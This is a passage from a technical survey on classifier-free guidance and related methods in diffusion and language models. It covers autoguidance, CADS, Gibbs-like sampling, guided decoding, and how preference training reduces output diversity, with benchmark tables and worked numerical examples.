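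With 32 steps, the schedule did better than constant guidance on all the reported quality measures and on the Vendi score, in both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. In version 1.5, it lowered FID from 72.79 to 69.95 and raised the Vendi score from 4.45 to 4.72. But this test used only one setting, γ = 23, which is far above normal. A lower constant weight might have matched the schedule, so the result does not show whether the schedule improves the trade-off between quality and diversity.

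The interval method did worse here than on ImageNet. With eight steps and the same fixed interval for every model, its CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 never exceeded 30.95, while constant guidance reached 31.38. Its Vendi scores were often the highest, but Jiang and Ma warn that broken images inflate this measure. For example, with four steps, constant guidance at γ = 23 had a Vendi score of 7.20 and a very poor FID of 137.

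The derived schedule needs no extra network evaluations, and the noise schedule determines its shape. The user still chooses the average weight.

### Subtracting a weaker version of the same model

The unconditional prediction in CFG describes a wider range of content than the conditional one. It is also usually less accurate, because the network has to cover every class at once and spends only a small part of its training on this task. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) argue in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* that the difference in accuracy produces much of the gain in image quality, while the difference in content reduces variety.

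Their method, autoguidance, keeps only the difference in accuracy:

guided prediction = weak + γ · (strong − weak)

Both models receive the same prompt and learn from the same data, but the weak one is smaller and has had less training. Training heavily penalises a diffusion model for missing any real image, so the model spreads probability too widely, including over malformed pictures. A weaker model makes similar but larger mistakes in the same places. Guidance follows the difference between the two models, which points towards better images, so it changes little where they agree.

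An invented example with bell curves shows how autoguidance can raise fidelity without removing real variety. Suppose the true variance is 1, the strong model's is 1.2 and the weak model's is 1.5, all with the same mean. At γ = 2, the tilted distribution has a precision of 2/1.2 − 1/1.5 = 1, so its variance matches the true one. A deterministic sampler gives a variance of 0.96, and the mean does not change. At γ = 4, the two variances fall to 0.75 and 0.61, so excessive autoguidance also removes real variety.

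On ImageNet-512, autoguidance gave EDM2-S an FID of 1.34, compared with 1.68 for the interval method, 2.23 for CFG and 2.56 without guidance. For EDM2-XXL, it reached 1.25, compared with 1.40 for the interval method. The weaker model used to guide EDM2-S was one size smaller and had a sixteenth of the training. Reducing only the weaker model's training gave an FID of 1.51, and reducing only its size gave 2.13.

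In autoguidance, the main model and the weak model must share the same kind of flaw. Karras and colleagues damaged a good model with 5 per cent dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, and used a copy with 10 per cent dropout as the weak model. Autoguidance lowered FID from 4.98 to 2.55, about the level of the undamaged model. When one model had dropout and the other had extra noise in its input, guidance gave no improvement.

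The lower FID indicates that autoguidance improves on CFG's trade-off between quality and diversity. The evidence that it does so by preserving variety is less direct, because Karras and colleagues left precision and recall for future work. They relied on example pictures, in which CFG drifted towards a few standard compositions per class while autoguidance kept more of the original layouts. Restricting autoguidance to an interval of noise levels reduced its benefit, which is expected if CFG's harm at high noise comes from the difference in content between its conditional and unconditional predictions.

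Training the weak model added about 3.6 per cent to the compute needed to train EDM2-S and 11 per cent for EDM2-XXL. The larger obstacle is that companies rarely release smaller, less-trained versions of their generators. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes replacing the separate weak model with a second run of the main model with dropout switched on. However, Karras and colleagues found that a weak model made by artificially degrading the main one did not work at all.

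Autoguidance also does not deliberately strengthen the prompt's influence, since both of its predictions use the prompt. For text-to-image generation, Karras and colleagues therefore tried mixing autoguidance with CFG, which lets the user trade visual variety against a more standard depiction.

### Adding noise to the prompt

Text and class labels enter a diffusion model as embeddings. Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, corrupt this embedding y during sampling:

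ŷ = √a · y + s · √(1 − a) · n

Here n is random Gaussian noise and s sets its strength. Early in sampling a = 0, so the model receives noise instead of the prompt. The value of a then rises linearly to 1, and the final steps use the clean prompt. Samples therefore spread out before the prompt takes full effect. Limited-interval guidance, by contrast, applies the prompt at normal strength from the start.

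On ImageNet at 256×256 pixels with γ = 5, CADS raised recall from 0.32 to 0.62 and improved FID from 20.83 to 9.47, while precision fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Gradually increasing the guidance weight from zero, without adding noise to the embedding, raised recall only to 0.39, so the noise does more than delay guidance.

A lower guidance weight alone would have produced most of the gain in recall. Without CADS, the same model at γ = 1.5 had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.57, so at about equal precision CADS added five points of recall rather than thirty. CADS also passes the FID test, with a best FID of 1.70 compared with 2.27 for the model's standard guided setting. That improvement again combined higher recall with lower precision, 0.77 instead of 0.83.

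CADS adds almost no computation, but the user must choose the noise strength and when the noise starts and stops fading. Sadat and colleagues used more noise at higher guidance weights. They found no loss of prompt adherence in Stable Diffusion, where the average CLIP score stayed at 0.31 (Jiang and Ma's scale is 100 times larger).

More recent tests are less favourable to CADS. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) compares it with a new method on FLUX.1-dev at γ = 5, after tuning both to the same levels of diversity. CADS had better image quality at medium and high diversity, but its CLIP score was clearly lower. For the prompt "a chef's display of ingredients and pastry creations", its pictures were photorealistic but contained no chef, and some had no pastries. On Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, extensive tuning found no useful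 setting, because either diversity hardly changed or the pictures largely departed from the prompt. The comparison comes from developers of a rival method, but the failure to follow prompts is consistent with how CADS works, since it withholds the prompt from the model while the layout forms.

CADS may weaken the match between image and prompt less when prompts are simple. *Letting Trajectories Spread* (2025) tests several diversity methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with single concepts such as "bus". At γ = 3, CADS lowered the CLIP score from 28.08 to 27.81, a drop smaller than the reported standard deviation of 0.42. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) reports that combining CADS with a method that guides coarse and fine image patterns separately worked better on an ImageNet model than either method alone.

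### Correcting the sampler

Because of the mismatch between noising and tilting, guided scores need not belong to any valid denoising process. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a Gaussian example. A valid process would have to end at the tilted distribution, but at every positive noise level the guided scores describe a narrower distribution than the tilted one with noise added.

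They also derive the missing term:

correct score = guided score + (γ − 1) · ∇R

R is the Rényi divergence of order γ, which is related to the KL divergence. It measures how much the prompt changes the distribution of clean images that could have produced the current noisy one. Its gradient points towards noisy images for which the prompt still changes this distribution a lot, and this usually spreads the samples out.

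In the bell-curve example with μ = 0 and γ = 5, the guided score at noise variance 1 is −1.7x and the correct one is −0.8x. The missing term is therefore +0.9x, a push away from the centre. At noise variance 0.01 the two scores are −3.95x and −3.85x, so the error has almost vanished. Computing the missing term for a real model is difficult, which is why Moufad and colleagues avoid guidance at high noise:

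1. Generate a complete image with γ = 1 or a moderate weight.
2. Add a limited amount of noise to it.
3. Remove that noise with a higher guidance weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps.

This procedure resembles Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one variable given another. With exact scores, a small amount of added noise and enough repetitions, it approaches the tilted distribution. A few repetitions preserve more variety because each image stays close to its unguided starting point. In the same bell-curve example, the variance starts at 1. Adding noise of variance 0.25 reduces it to 0.52 after one round and 0.32 after two, still above the tilted distribution's 0.25. Adding noise of variance 1 reduces it to 0.15 and then 0.09, so large amounts of noise narrow the distribution too much, as ordinary guidance does.

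Moufad and colleagues compared four methods on the same two EDM2 models, with 32 steps and 50,000 images per run. CFG++ applies guidance to the estimate of the clean image but uses the unconditional prediction to add back the remaining noise.

| Model | Method | FID | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | CFG | 2.30 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| EDM2-S | Limited interval | 1.71 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
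| EDM2-S | CFG++ | 2.89 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| EDM2-S | Gibbs-like | 1.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| EDM2-XXL | CFG | 1.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| EDM2-XXL | Limited interval | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| EDM2-XXL | CFG++ | 2.30 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| EDM2-XXL | Gibbs-like | 1.48 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On EDM2-XXL, the interval and the Gibbs-like sampler each beat CFG by three points in both precision and recall, which is good evidence that they improved the precision-recall curve. On EDM2-S, the interval had higher recall and the Gibbs-like sampler had higher precision, so they could be at different points on the same improved curve. CFG++ was worse than CFG on every measure in the table.

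The similar results are unsurprising because, with exact scores, adding noise to an unguided image recreates the distribution the sampler passed through at that noise level. One round is then equivalent to guidance over the interval from that level down to zero, and the methods differ only if there are further rounds.

Moufad and colleagues gave their sampler the same total number of steps as CFG, but it has more settings to tune: the starting weight, the later weight, the amount of noise, the number of rounds and the division of steps between them. Two rounds did better than one, but using more than two left too few steps for each and blurred fine detail. In a text-to-audio test, starting without guidance gave weaker results on two of three measures, so they recommend a moderate starting weight for audio and text-to-image models.

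### Preserving diversity during distillation

Diversity-rewarded CFG distillation trains a student model to imitate guided outputs and adds a reward for differences between its samples for the same prompt. The student needs only one prediction per sampling step. The weight on the reward controls how far the student's outputs can differ from those of its guided teacher.

*Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) uses a related penalty for a one-step image generator G. For two starting noises z₁ and z₂, the penalty is

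‖z₁ − z₂‖ / ‖G(z₁) − G(z₂)‖

which becomes large when different noises produce similar pictures. The paper also warns of "double guidance", in which training applies CFG to a student that is already learning guided behaviour from its teacher. On ImageNet, this eventually drove the student towards a single mode per class and worsened FID. The paper therefore recommends the penalty without CFG for ImageNet, but keeps CFG for text-to-image models, where prompt adherence matters more.

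Limited-interval guidance also has a counterpart in training. *1.x-Distill* (2026) switches off the teacher's guidance for the early denoising steps and keeps it for the later ones. This improved diversity without a reported loss of fidelity, whereas reducing the teacher's guidance weight at every step damaged fine detail.

Developers can also train an already distilled model further to recover diversity. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) describes training a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for up to 1,900 more updates. Measured on ten images for each of 5,000 prompts, diversity in an image-embedding space rose from 0.213 to 0.290, and it increased for 92 per cent of the prompts. This gain alone does not prove a better trade-off.

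Training for human preference can remove the diversity that these methods recover. *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that CFG and reward training each reduce diversity during distillation. Lowering the reward weight restored some diversity but lost part of the gain in preference scores, so adjusting it changes the balance between the two without improving the trade-off.

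## Guidance weights in language models and other token-by-token generators

An image model revises the whole picture at every denoising step. Most language models instead settle on one token before moving to the next, so guidance acts on the probabilities of a single token at a time. Sanchez and colleagues combine the logits like this:

guided logit = logit without the prompt + γ · (logit with the prompt − logit without the prompt)

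Guidance requires two forward passes per token. The input to one is the prompt and the text so far. The input to the other is the last token of the prompt and the text so far; that one prompt token gives the pass something to start from. The second pass doubles both the computation and the memory used to store intermediate results for earlier tokens. Sanchez and colleagues compared a guided model with an unguided one twice as large, which uses the same amount of computation. They found no significant difference on five of nine benchmarks, while the guided model did better on two and the larger model on the other two.

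The second pass can use a negative prompt, text that the output should move away from, instead of no prompt. The negative prompt's logits then replace the unprompted logits in the formula and cancel out at γ = 1. In one experiment, the negative prompt was a chatbot's default instruction to write an appropriate response, and the prompt was the same instruction with "a sad response" at the end. Because the two texts are otherwise nearly identical, the difference between their logits mainly reflects the request for sadness.

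The two sets of logits can also come from different models. Contrastive decoding, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts from the logits of a smaller model, much as autoguidance starts from a weaker image model.

### Single tokens and whole texts

For a single token, the formula gives exactly the tilted distribution. For a longer text it does not, because the softmax normalises the probabilities again at every position. The sum that it divides by is

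Z(text so far) = Σ p(token) · ( p(token | prompt) / p(token) )^γ

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens, and both probabilities also depend on the text so far. Two texts that begin differently therefore go through different divisions. The tilted distribution over whole texts divides every text by the same constant. Sanchez and colleagues multiply the token formulas together and treat the product as proportional to the tilted distribution, which leaves out these varying sums.

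An invented example with two tokens shows the difference. The first token is A or B, and the prompt raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6. After A, the second token is always X. After B, it is X or Y, and the prompt raises the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Text | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Ratio | Tilted, γ = 5 | Token by token, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A X | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
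| B X | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| B Y | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.04 | 0.80 | | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The text B X has the highest ratio, so the tilted distribution concentrates on it as the weight grows. The token-by-token sampler concentrates on A X instead, because A has a higher ratio than B at the first position (1.2 against 0.8) and the prompt's strong preference for X after B can't affect the choice of first token. At γ = 5, the sampler's output has about half the entropy of the tilted distribution.

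To reproduce the tilted distribution, the sampler would have to multiply each candidate token's weight by Z, the sum over everything that could follow that token. In this example, Z is 1 for A and about 9.4 for B. For longer texts, computing Z would mean summing over all possible continuations. The logarithm of Z is γ − 1 times the Rényi divergence between the continuations with and without the prompt, so it is the text counterpart of the term that Moufad and colleagues found missing from guided diffusion.

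Under the approximation, the earlier guarantee that a higher weight never lowers the mean log-ratio still holds for each token given the text before it, but not for whole texts. In the example, the mean log-ratio of the whole text is 0.17 at γ = 1, rises to 0.23 at γ = 2 and falls to 0.20 at γ = 5.

The error can also preserve variety. If the prompt leaves A and B equally likely and everything else stays the same, token-by-token guidance keeps them at 50 per cent each at any weight, while the tilted distribution at γ = 5 gives 90 per cent to B. Experiments are therefore needed, in addition to the algebra, to find out how much diversity a guided language model loses.

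### Lower entropy, different tokens

Sanchez and colleagues measured token entropy with Falcon-7B, a base model, on 32,902 examples from P3, a collection of prompts for many language tasks. Mean entropy was 5.4 without guidance and 4.7 at γ = 1.5. If these figures are in nats, guidance halved the effective number of next tokens, from about 220 to about 110. They report the same findings with a second model, RedPajama-3B, and a second dataset.

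Halving the number of choices at every token would cut the number of equally likely versions of a 20-token response to about a millionth. This holds only if the averages come from each sampler's own texts. Many of the lost versions would also differ only in wording.

Guidance also changed which tokens were likely. Sanchez and colleagues compared the smallest sets of tokens that hold 90 per cent of the probability, and the guided set shared only about half its tokens with the unguided one. Guidance changed the order of the top tokens too, which lowering the temperature cannot do. After "The dragon flew over Paris, France", it made tokens related to dragons and Paris more likely, and other places ("Queensland") and dates ("1913") less likely.

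The instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B had entropy close to that of the guided base model, but the two favoured largely different tokens. On the whole, the unguided base model was more similar to the instruction-tuned model than the guided one was. The guided and instruction-tuned models agreed most on long, specific questions and least on vague, open-ended ones, where variety matters most. Guidance and instruction tuning can therefore reduce entropy by similar amounts but produce different outputs, so results for one are weak evidence about the other.

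Diversity can also narrow within a single text. Sanchez and colleagues print two GPT-2-medium continuations of the dragon sentence. The unguided one drifts into a story about Nazi Germany. The one generated at γ = 1.5 stays with the dragon but uses "the dragon was born" four times in a few short paragraphs. This is one pair of samples from a small model, but it shows how a text can keep to its prompt through repetition.

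### One attempt against a hundred

The best evidence on useful variety comes from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python tasks. Each prompt contains the start of a function and a description of its purpose, and automatic tests check the completed code. Sanchez and colleagues ran CodeGen-350M, a small code model, at six guidance weights and three temperatures. They measured pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts, for k = 1 and k = 100.

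| γ | Pass@1, T = 0.2 | Pass@100, T = 0.2 | Pass@1, T = 0.6 | Pass@100, T = 0.6 | Pass@1, T = 0.8 | Pass@100, T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 22.0% | 8.9% | 23.7% | 7.2% | 29.4% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% | 10.0% | 25.5% | 7.8% | 22.5% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% | 9.7% | 23.7% | 8.3% | 24.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 9.9% | 24.9% | 8.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.75 | 10.3% | 18.2% | 9.2% | 23.7% | 7.7% | 24.2% |
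| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% | 7.6% | 20.1% | 7.4% | 21.3% |

At a temperature of 0.2, a guidance weight of 1.1 raises the score for a single attempt but already lowers it for 100 attempts. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the drop to hard tasks, many of which had a small success rate without guidance and a rate of zero with it. They describe the result as better adherence to the prompt "at the small cost of reduced variability and creativity".

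A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one task has a success rate of 80 per cent and another 2 per cent. Suppose also that guidance at γ = 2 squares the odds of success, as it would if every output were equally likely without the prompt. The success rates become 94 per cent and 0.04 per cent. Average pass@1 rises from 41 to 47 per cent. Average pass@100 falls from 93 to 52 per cent, because the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at the second task succeeds drops from 87 to 4 per cent. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in images.

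The measured effect is less regular than the calculated one. The fall from 22.0 to 20.1 per cent is about three tasks. At a temperature of 0.6, mild guidance improved both scores, and pass@100 dropped below its unguided level only at γ = 2. At the two lower temperatures, pass@1 was also below its unguided level at γ = 2, so some of the loss there comes from worse code rather than less variety.

The results at a temperature of 0.8 are the clearest evidence of narrowing, because every guided setting did better than the unguided one on a single attempt but worse over 100 attempts. At γ = 2, the single-attempt success rate was about the same as without guidance (7.4 against 7.2 per cent), but 100 attempts solved about 13 fewer tasks. Even at this temperature, pass@100 rises and falls between neighbouring weights, so differences of a few points may be noise.

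Temperature also moves pass@1 and pass@100 in opposite directions. Without guidance, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered pass@1 from 11.0 to 7.2 per cent and raised pass@100 from 22.0 to 29.4 per cent. At a temperature of 0.6, a guidance weight of 1.1 gave a pass@1 of 10.0 per cent and a pass@100 of 25.5 per cent, a better combination than the unguided model reached at that temperature. Testing guidance weights at only one temperature can therefore give a misleading picture of what is lost by using guidance.

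### What the higher weight buys

Other tests by Sanchez and colleagues measure accuracy rather than diversity. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a guidance weight of 1.5 raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B from 73.6 to 81.3 per cent. Every model did worse with guidance on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On arithmetic problems with written-out reasoning, guidance increased the share of answers that the scoring program could read. Accuracy improved at low weights but fell above 1.5, although the answers remained well formed.

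In a small code experiment, GPT-J used the requested programming language 73 per cent of the time without guidance (γ = 1), 86 per cent at γ = 1.25 and 77 per cent at γ = 1.75. When the prompt named no language, variety barely changed. The mix of C, Java, Python and non-code text had an entropy of 1.21 nats at γ = 1 and 1.20 at γ = 1.75, calculated from the published counts. This estimate is rough, with at most 25 outputs per weight, but it matches the algebra, which predicts that guidance has little effect on features the prompt doesn't influence.

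The best weight depends on the prompt. At γ = 2, CodeGen-350M did worse on HumanEval. But when the researchers asked the same model for a function that draws a red square, γ = 2 raised the number of programs returning the right type of data from 289 to 546 out of 1,600.

Sanchez and colleagues tested whether guidance makes a chatbot follow its system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's question. They combined system prompts such as "write a rap response" with 46 user questions, and used the default instruction as the negative prompt. GPT4All-J, an open model, answered each combination once without guidance and once at a random whole-number weight from 1 to 6. Seventy-one volunteers compared the two answers without knowing which one used guidance, and cast 611 votes.

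Adherence to the system prompt was best at γ = 3, where voters preferred the guided answer 75 per cent of the time. The guided answer won 52 per cent of the time on relevance to the user's question, so the gain in style did not make answers less relevant. If the votes were evenly spread over the weights, each weight had about 100 votes and a margin of error of around eight points. The study could not measure diversity, because it generated only one answer per combination at each setting.

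Outside the chatbot study, the best weights for text were mostly below 2, much lower than in text-to-image models. Sanchez and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that predictions with and without the prompt may differ more in text. When they differ greatly, a high weight can produce nonsense. Suppose a sensible token has a probability of 0.5 with the prompt and 0.25 without it, while a token that is almost certainly wrong has a probability of 0.001 with the prompt and one in ten million without it. At γ = 1.5, the sensible token is still seven times as likely as the wrong one, but at γ = 2 the wrong one is ten times as likely as the sensible one. A negative prompt that resembles the prompt gives most tokens similar probabilities under both, which is probably why a weight of 3 still worked for the chatbot.

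All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the model in the HumanEval table is tiny by current standards. A larger model has fewer tasks on which it succeeds only by luck, so its balance between pass@1 and pass@100 could be quite different.

### Diffusion language models

Some language models generate all their tokens together by removing noise. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, trained one to paraphrase questions from Quora. The model starts with a random vector for each token, removes noise from all of them in 20 steps and replaces each with the nearest token embedding. No token is final until the end, so the model avoids the problem of choosing the first token too early, but the mismatch between noising and tilting remains.

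Buzzard measured quality with BLEU, the overlap with a human-written paraphrase, and diversity with self-BLEU over five outputs per question. A higher self-BLEU means the outputs are less varied. In the table, "clamping" means moving each vector to the nearest token after every step rather than only at the end.

| Sampling | γ | BLEU | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 25.8 | 44.2 |
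| Ordinary | 1 | 28.9 | 55.4 |
| Clamping | 1 | 34.2 | 78.4 |
| Clamping | 3 | 34.8 | 88.6 |

Raising γ from 0.75 to 1 increased BLEU by three points, but it also increased self-BLEU by 11 points, which means the outputs were less diverse. With clamping, raising γ from 1 to 3 reduced diversity by about as much but increased BLEU by only 0.6 points. Clamping alone reduced diversity more than either change in γ, because it commits the model to particular words early.

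Without clamping, quality was highest at γ = 2.5, and weights above 1 again improved quality but reduced diversity. Buzzard prints five outputs for each of three questions at each weight. All 15 are distinct at γ = 0.5, compared with 12 at γ = 1 and 11 at γ = 2.5. Many of the extra versions at γ = 0.5 are ungrammatical, such as "how can i good for an engineer?", so much of the variety that guidance removed in these examples had little value.

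Late in sampling, the predictions with and without the prompt often lie close to the same token, and the difference between them is mostly error. A constant weight amplifies that error and leaves the vectors far from any real token. Buzzard therefore also tried a weight that falls linearly to zero during sampling. This schedule allowed higher starting weights and reached a higher peak quality, but it did not outperform a constant weight at every level of diversity. It also applies the most guidance at the start of sampling, and Jin and colleagues found that guidance at that stage made images of the same prompt more alike.

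Buzzard's model also had a counterpart to temperature, a random choice among nearby tokens instead of the nearest one. Making this random choice at every step gave better quality than ordinary sampling at equal diversity. Clamping both predictions before guidance worked better than clamping the guided result, which was often so far from any token that the nearest one was nearly arbitrary.

This was a small study on one dataset. Buzzard also made each output the same length as the human paraphrase, which raises the quality scores and removes one source of variety.

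### Generators that predict vectors, for text and sound

*Projected Autoregression* (Naparstek, 2026) adapts a language model with 3 billion parameters to generate text from left to right by predicting each token's embedding instead of choosing from a fixed vocabulary. The model can revise the embedding for several steps before converting it to a word. Guidance multiplies the difference between two predicted vectors, one made with access to the earlier text and one without. Unlike a language model that outputs logits, this model had to be trained to predict without the earlier text, so Naparstek hid that text in half of the training steps.

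The final conversion always picks the nearest token, so differences between runs come from the random vectors at the start. The guidance weight acts on positions in embedding space rather than on log-probabilities, so the tilted distribution does not describe the result. Naparstek lists "interpretable lookahead" as the effect of guidance. This concerns the vectors still being revised, not the variety of finished texts.

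*Generative Audio Language Modeling with Continuous-valued Tokens and Masked Next-Token Prediction* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an audio generator that represents a ten-second clip as 256 vectors. A transformer reads the caption and the earlier vectors, and a small diffusion network then produces the next vector from noise. Guidance acts inside the diffusion network, so the method has both the error from noising and the error from guiding each token separately.

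The weight changes with position. In terms of γ (their weight plus one), the i-th of n vectors gets

γ_i = 2 + (γ_1 − 2) · ( 1 − (i − 1)/(n − 1) )

By default, Yang and colleagues lower the guidance weight from 8 to 2 over the clip, to tie the start closely to the caption and leave more freedom later. Ziv and colleagues had used this schedule in 2024 for another audio generator. Yang and colleagues found that it worked better than a constant weight and better than the linear schedule of MAR, an image generator that also produces vectors with a small diffusion network.

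Whether a falling schedule preserves variety depends on when the important choices occur. Suppose the first token decides between two kinds of output, with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent given the prompt and 50 per cent each without it. A weight of 8 reduces the rarer kind to 0.1 per cent, a constant weight of 5 (the schedule's average) to 1.4 per cent, and a weight of 2 only to 16 per cent. If early tokens settle the main features, a falling schedule removes whole kinds of output and then allows variation in the details.

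Yang and colleagues first found the best starting weight, about γ = 8, at a temperature of 1, then varied the temperature with the weight fixed. Temperature here multiplies the random noise that the small network adds at each step. Different quality measures favoured different temperatures, so they kept 1. This search would miss a higher weight that works well only at a higher temperature. They describe guidance as giving up diversity for fidelity, but their measures score clips across a whole list of captions, so they cannot show how similar the clips for any one caption become.

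## How preference training narrows text, and how mixing in the base model widens it

A preference-trained language model (λ = 1) has already lost much of the variety in its text before any amplification. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten responses to each of a set of open-ended chat prompts and grouped them by meaning. The base model Llama-3-8B, trained only to predict text, gave 8.1 distinct answers per prompt, while its post-trained version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave 2.6. Quality also rose substantially, with the average score from a reward model increasing from 1.3 for the base model to 7.6 for the Instruct version.

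Post-training has two main parts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example responses, and preference training then raises the probability of responses that human raters or a reward model score highly. The reference model for preference training is usually the SFT model, so any variety lost during SFT is already missing at λ = 0.

### Why training for reward concentrates probability

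*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the collapse in diversity to training that maximises only the mean reward. Suppose three answers to a prompt earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0.9. At the optimum, the model never gives the third answer, and it can divide its probability between the other two in any way, including putting all of it on one.

With the KL penalty, the optimum is the reference model reweighted by exp(R(y)/β), so equally rewarded answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. An answer whose reward is 0.1 lower becomes 2.7 times rarer at β = 0.1 and 148 times rarer at β = 0.02. A small penalty therefore almost excludes slightly worse answers, while a large one keeps the model close to a reference that people like less. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues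 that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

Real training can still drop equally good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Developers commonly pair the highest-scoring response in a sample with the lowest-scoring one, which leaves out other responses that are just as good.

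Lanchantin and colleagues tested a case in which all valid answers earn the same reward. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random first name, birthplace and occupation in a fixed format, and gave correctly formatted replies a reward of 1 and all others 0. The exact optimum would make invalid replies rarer without changing the relative frequencies of the valid ones. They generated 10,000 replies from each model and counted unique names, birthplaces and occupations as a share of the valid replies. DPO on a fixed set of samples gave an average of 20.4 per cent. Online DPO, which keeps drawing new training samples from the changing model, gave 8.5 per cent. As the model's replies become less varied, so do its new training samples, which reduces diversity further.

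The untrained model had a share of 24.1 per cent, but only 45.5 per cent of its replies were valid. A smaller set of replies contains fewer repeats, so comparing the untrained model with the DPO versions overstates the loss from DPO. Both DPO versions produced over 99 per cent valid replies, so the difference between them is real.

A model may also be unable to represent the optimum. If it cannot be both broad and valid, a weak penalty favours validity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on very small models in which each token depends only on the one before. With a weak penalty (β = 0.02), 99.6 per cent of outputs were valid, but their entropy averaged only 0.23 and their distribution was far from the target. The model of the same type that best covered the target produced valid outputs only 43 per cent of the time.

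*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes such behaviour to the direction of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning uses the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own outputs and so penalises it little for missing a mode. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL, which averages over the target's outputs and penalises every missing mode. Lanchantin and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison of several divergences for DPO, in which reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the least diversity, and forward KL gave the most diversity but lower accuracy. Changing the direction does not always solve the problem, however, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, citing work by GX-Chen and colleagues which shows that common rewards and penalties can produce concentrated optima in both directions.

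### Raters who prefer typical text

The reward itself may favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

R(y) = u(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

where u(y) is the response's real usefulness and α the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

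π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( u(y)/β )

Among equally useful answers, this has the same effect as lowering the reference model's temperature. If α = β, the exponent is 2, so an answer that was four times as likely as an equally useful alternative becomes 16 times as likely. With a preference weight λ between 0 and 1, the exponent is 1 + λα/β, so the sharpening increases steadily with λ. Even perfect optimisation would not remove this effect, because the bias is in the ratings.

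*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias with 6,874 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and have equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the response that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. These values cannot be used directly in the exponent, because the test used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The more typical response may also have been more useful because it was clearer, even when both were equally correct.

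### How far the branching factor falls

Yang and colleagues measured the narrowing token by token with the branching factor, the effective number of choices for the next token. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 on exam questions, text with banned words, news, stories and continuations of random strings. Post-training typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five, but the drop could be much larger at the start of a response, for example from 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor far more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. The branching factor also fell in the OLMo-2 and Qwen families, and the reduction was mildest in OLMo-2.

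The branching factor declined over the course of a response in base models as well as post-trained ones. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own words. A model's own text therefore makes its next words more predictable, and post-training adds to this effect by lowering the starting level and steepening the early decline.

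A few words can start the narrowing. In another experiment, a 70-billion-parameter base model wrote most of each response, but a small post-trained model supplied a word wherever the base model's prediction was uncertain. The branching factor dropped quickly. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly uses openings such as "Sure" to steer the model towards predictable continuations that the base model already contained.

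Raising the temperature doesn't simply undo this narrowing, because it makes nonsensical tokens more likely along with sensible alternatives. Suppose one token has a probability of 97 per cent, a sensible alternative has 2 per cent, and a thousand nonsensical tokens share the remaining 1 per cent. At a temperature of 1.5, the alternative rises to about 5 per cent, but the nonsensical tokens together rise to 31 per cent. Cutting off unlikely tokens would remove the nonsense, but it could also remove sensible alternatives. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Peeperkorn and colleagues that higher temperatures relate only weakly to judged novelty and more strongly to incoherence.

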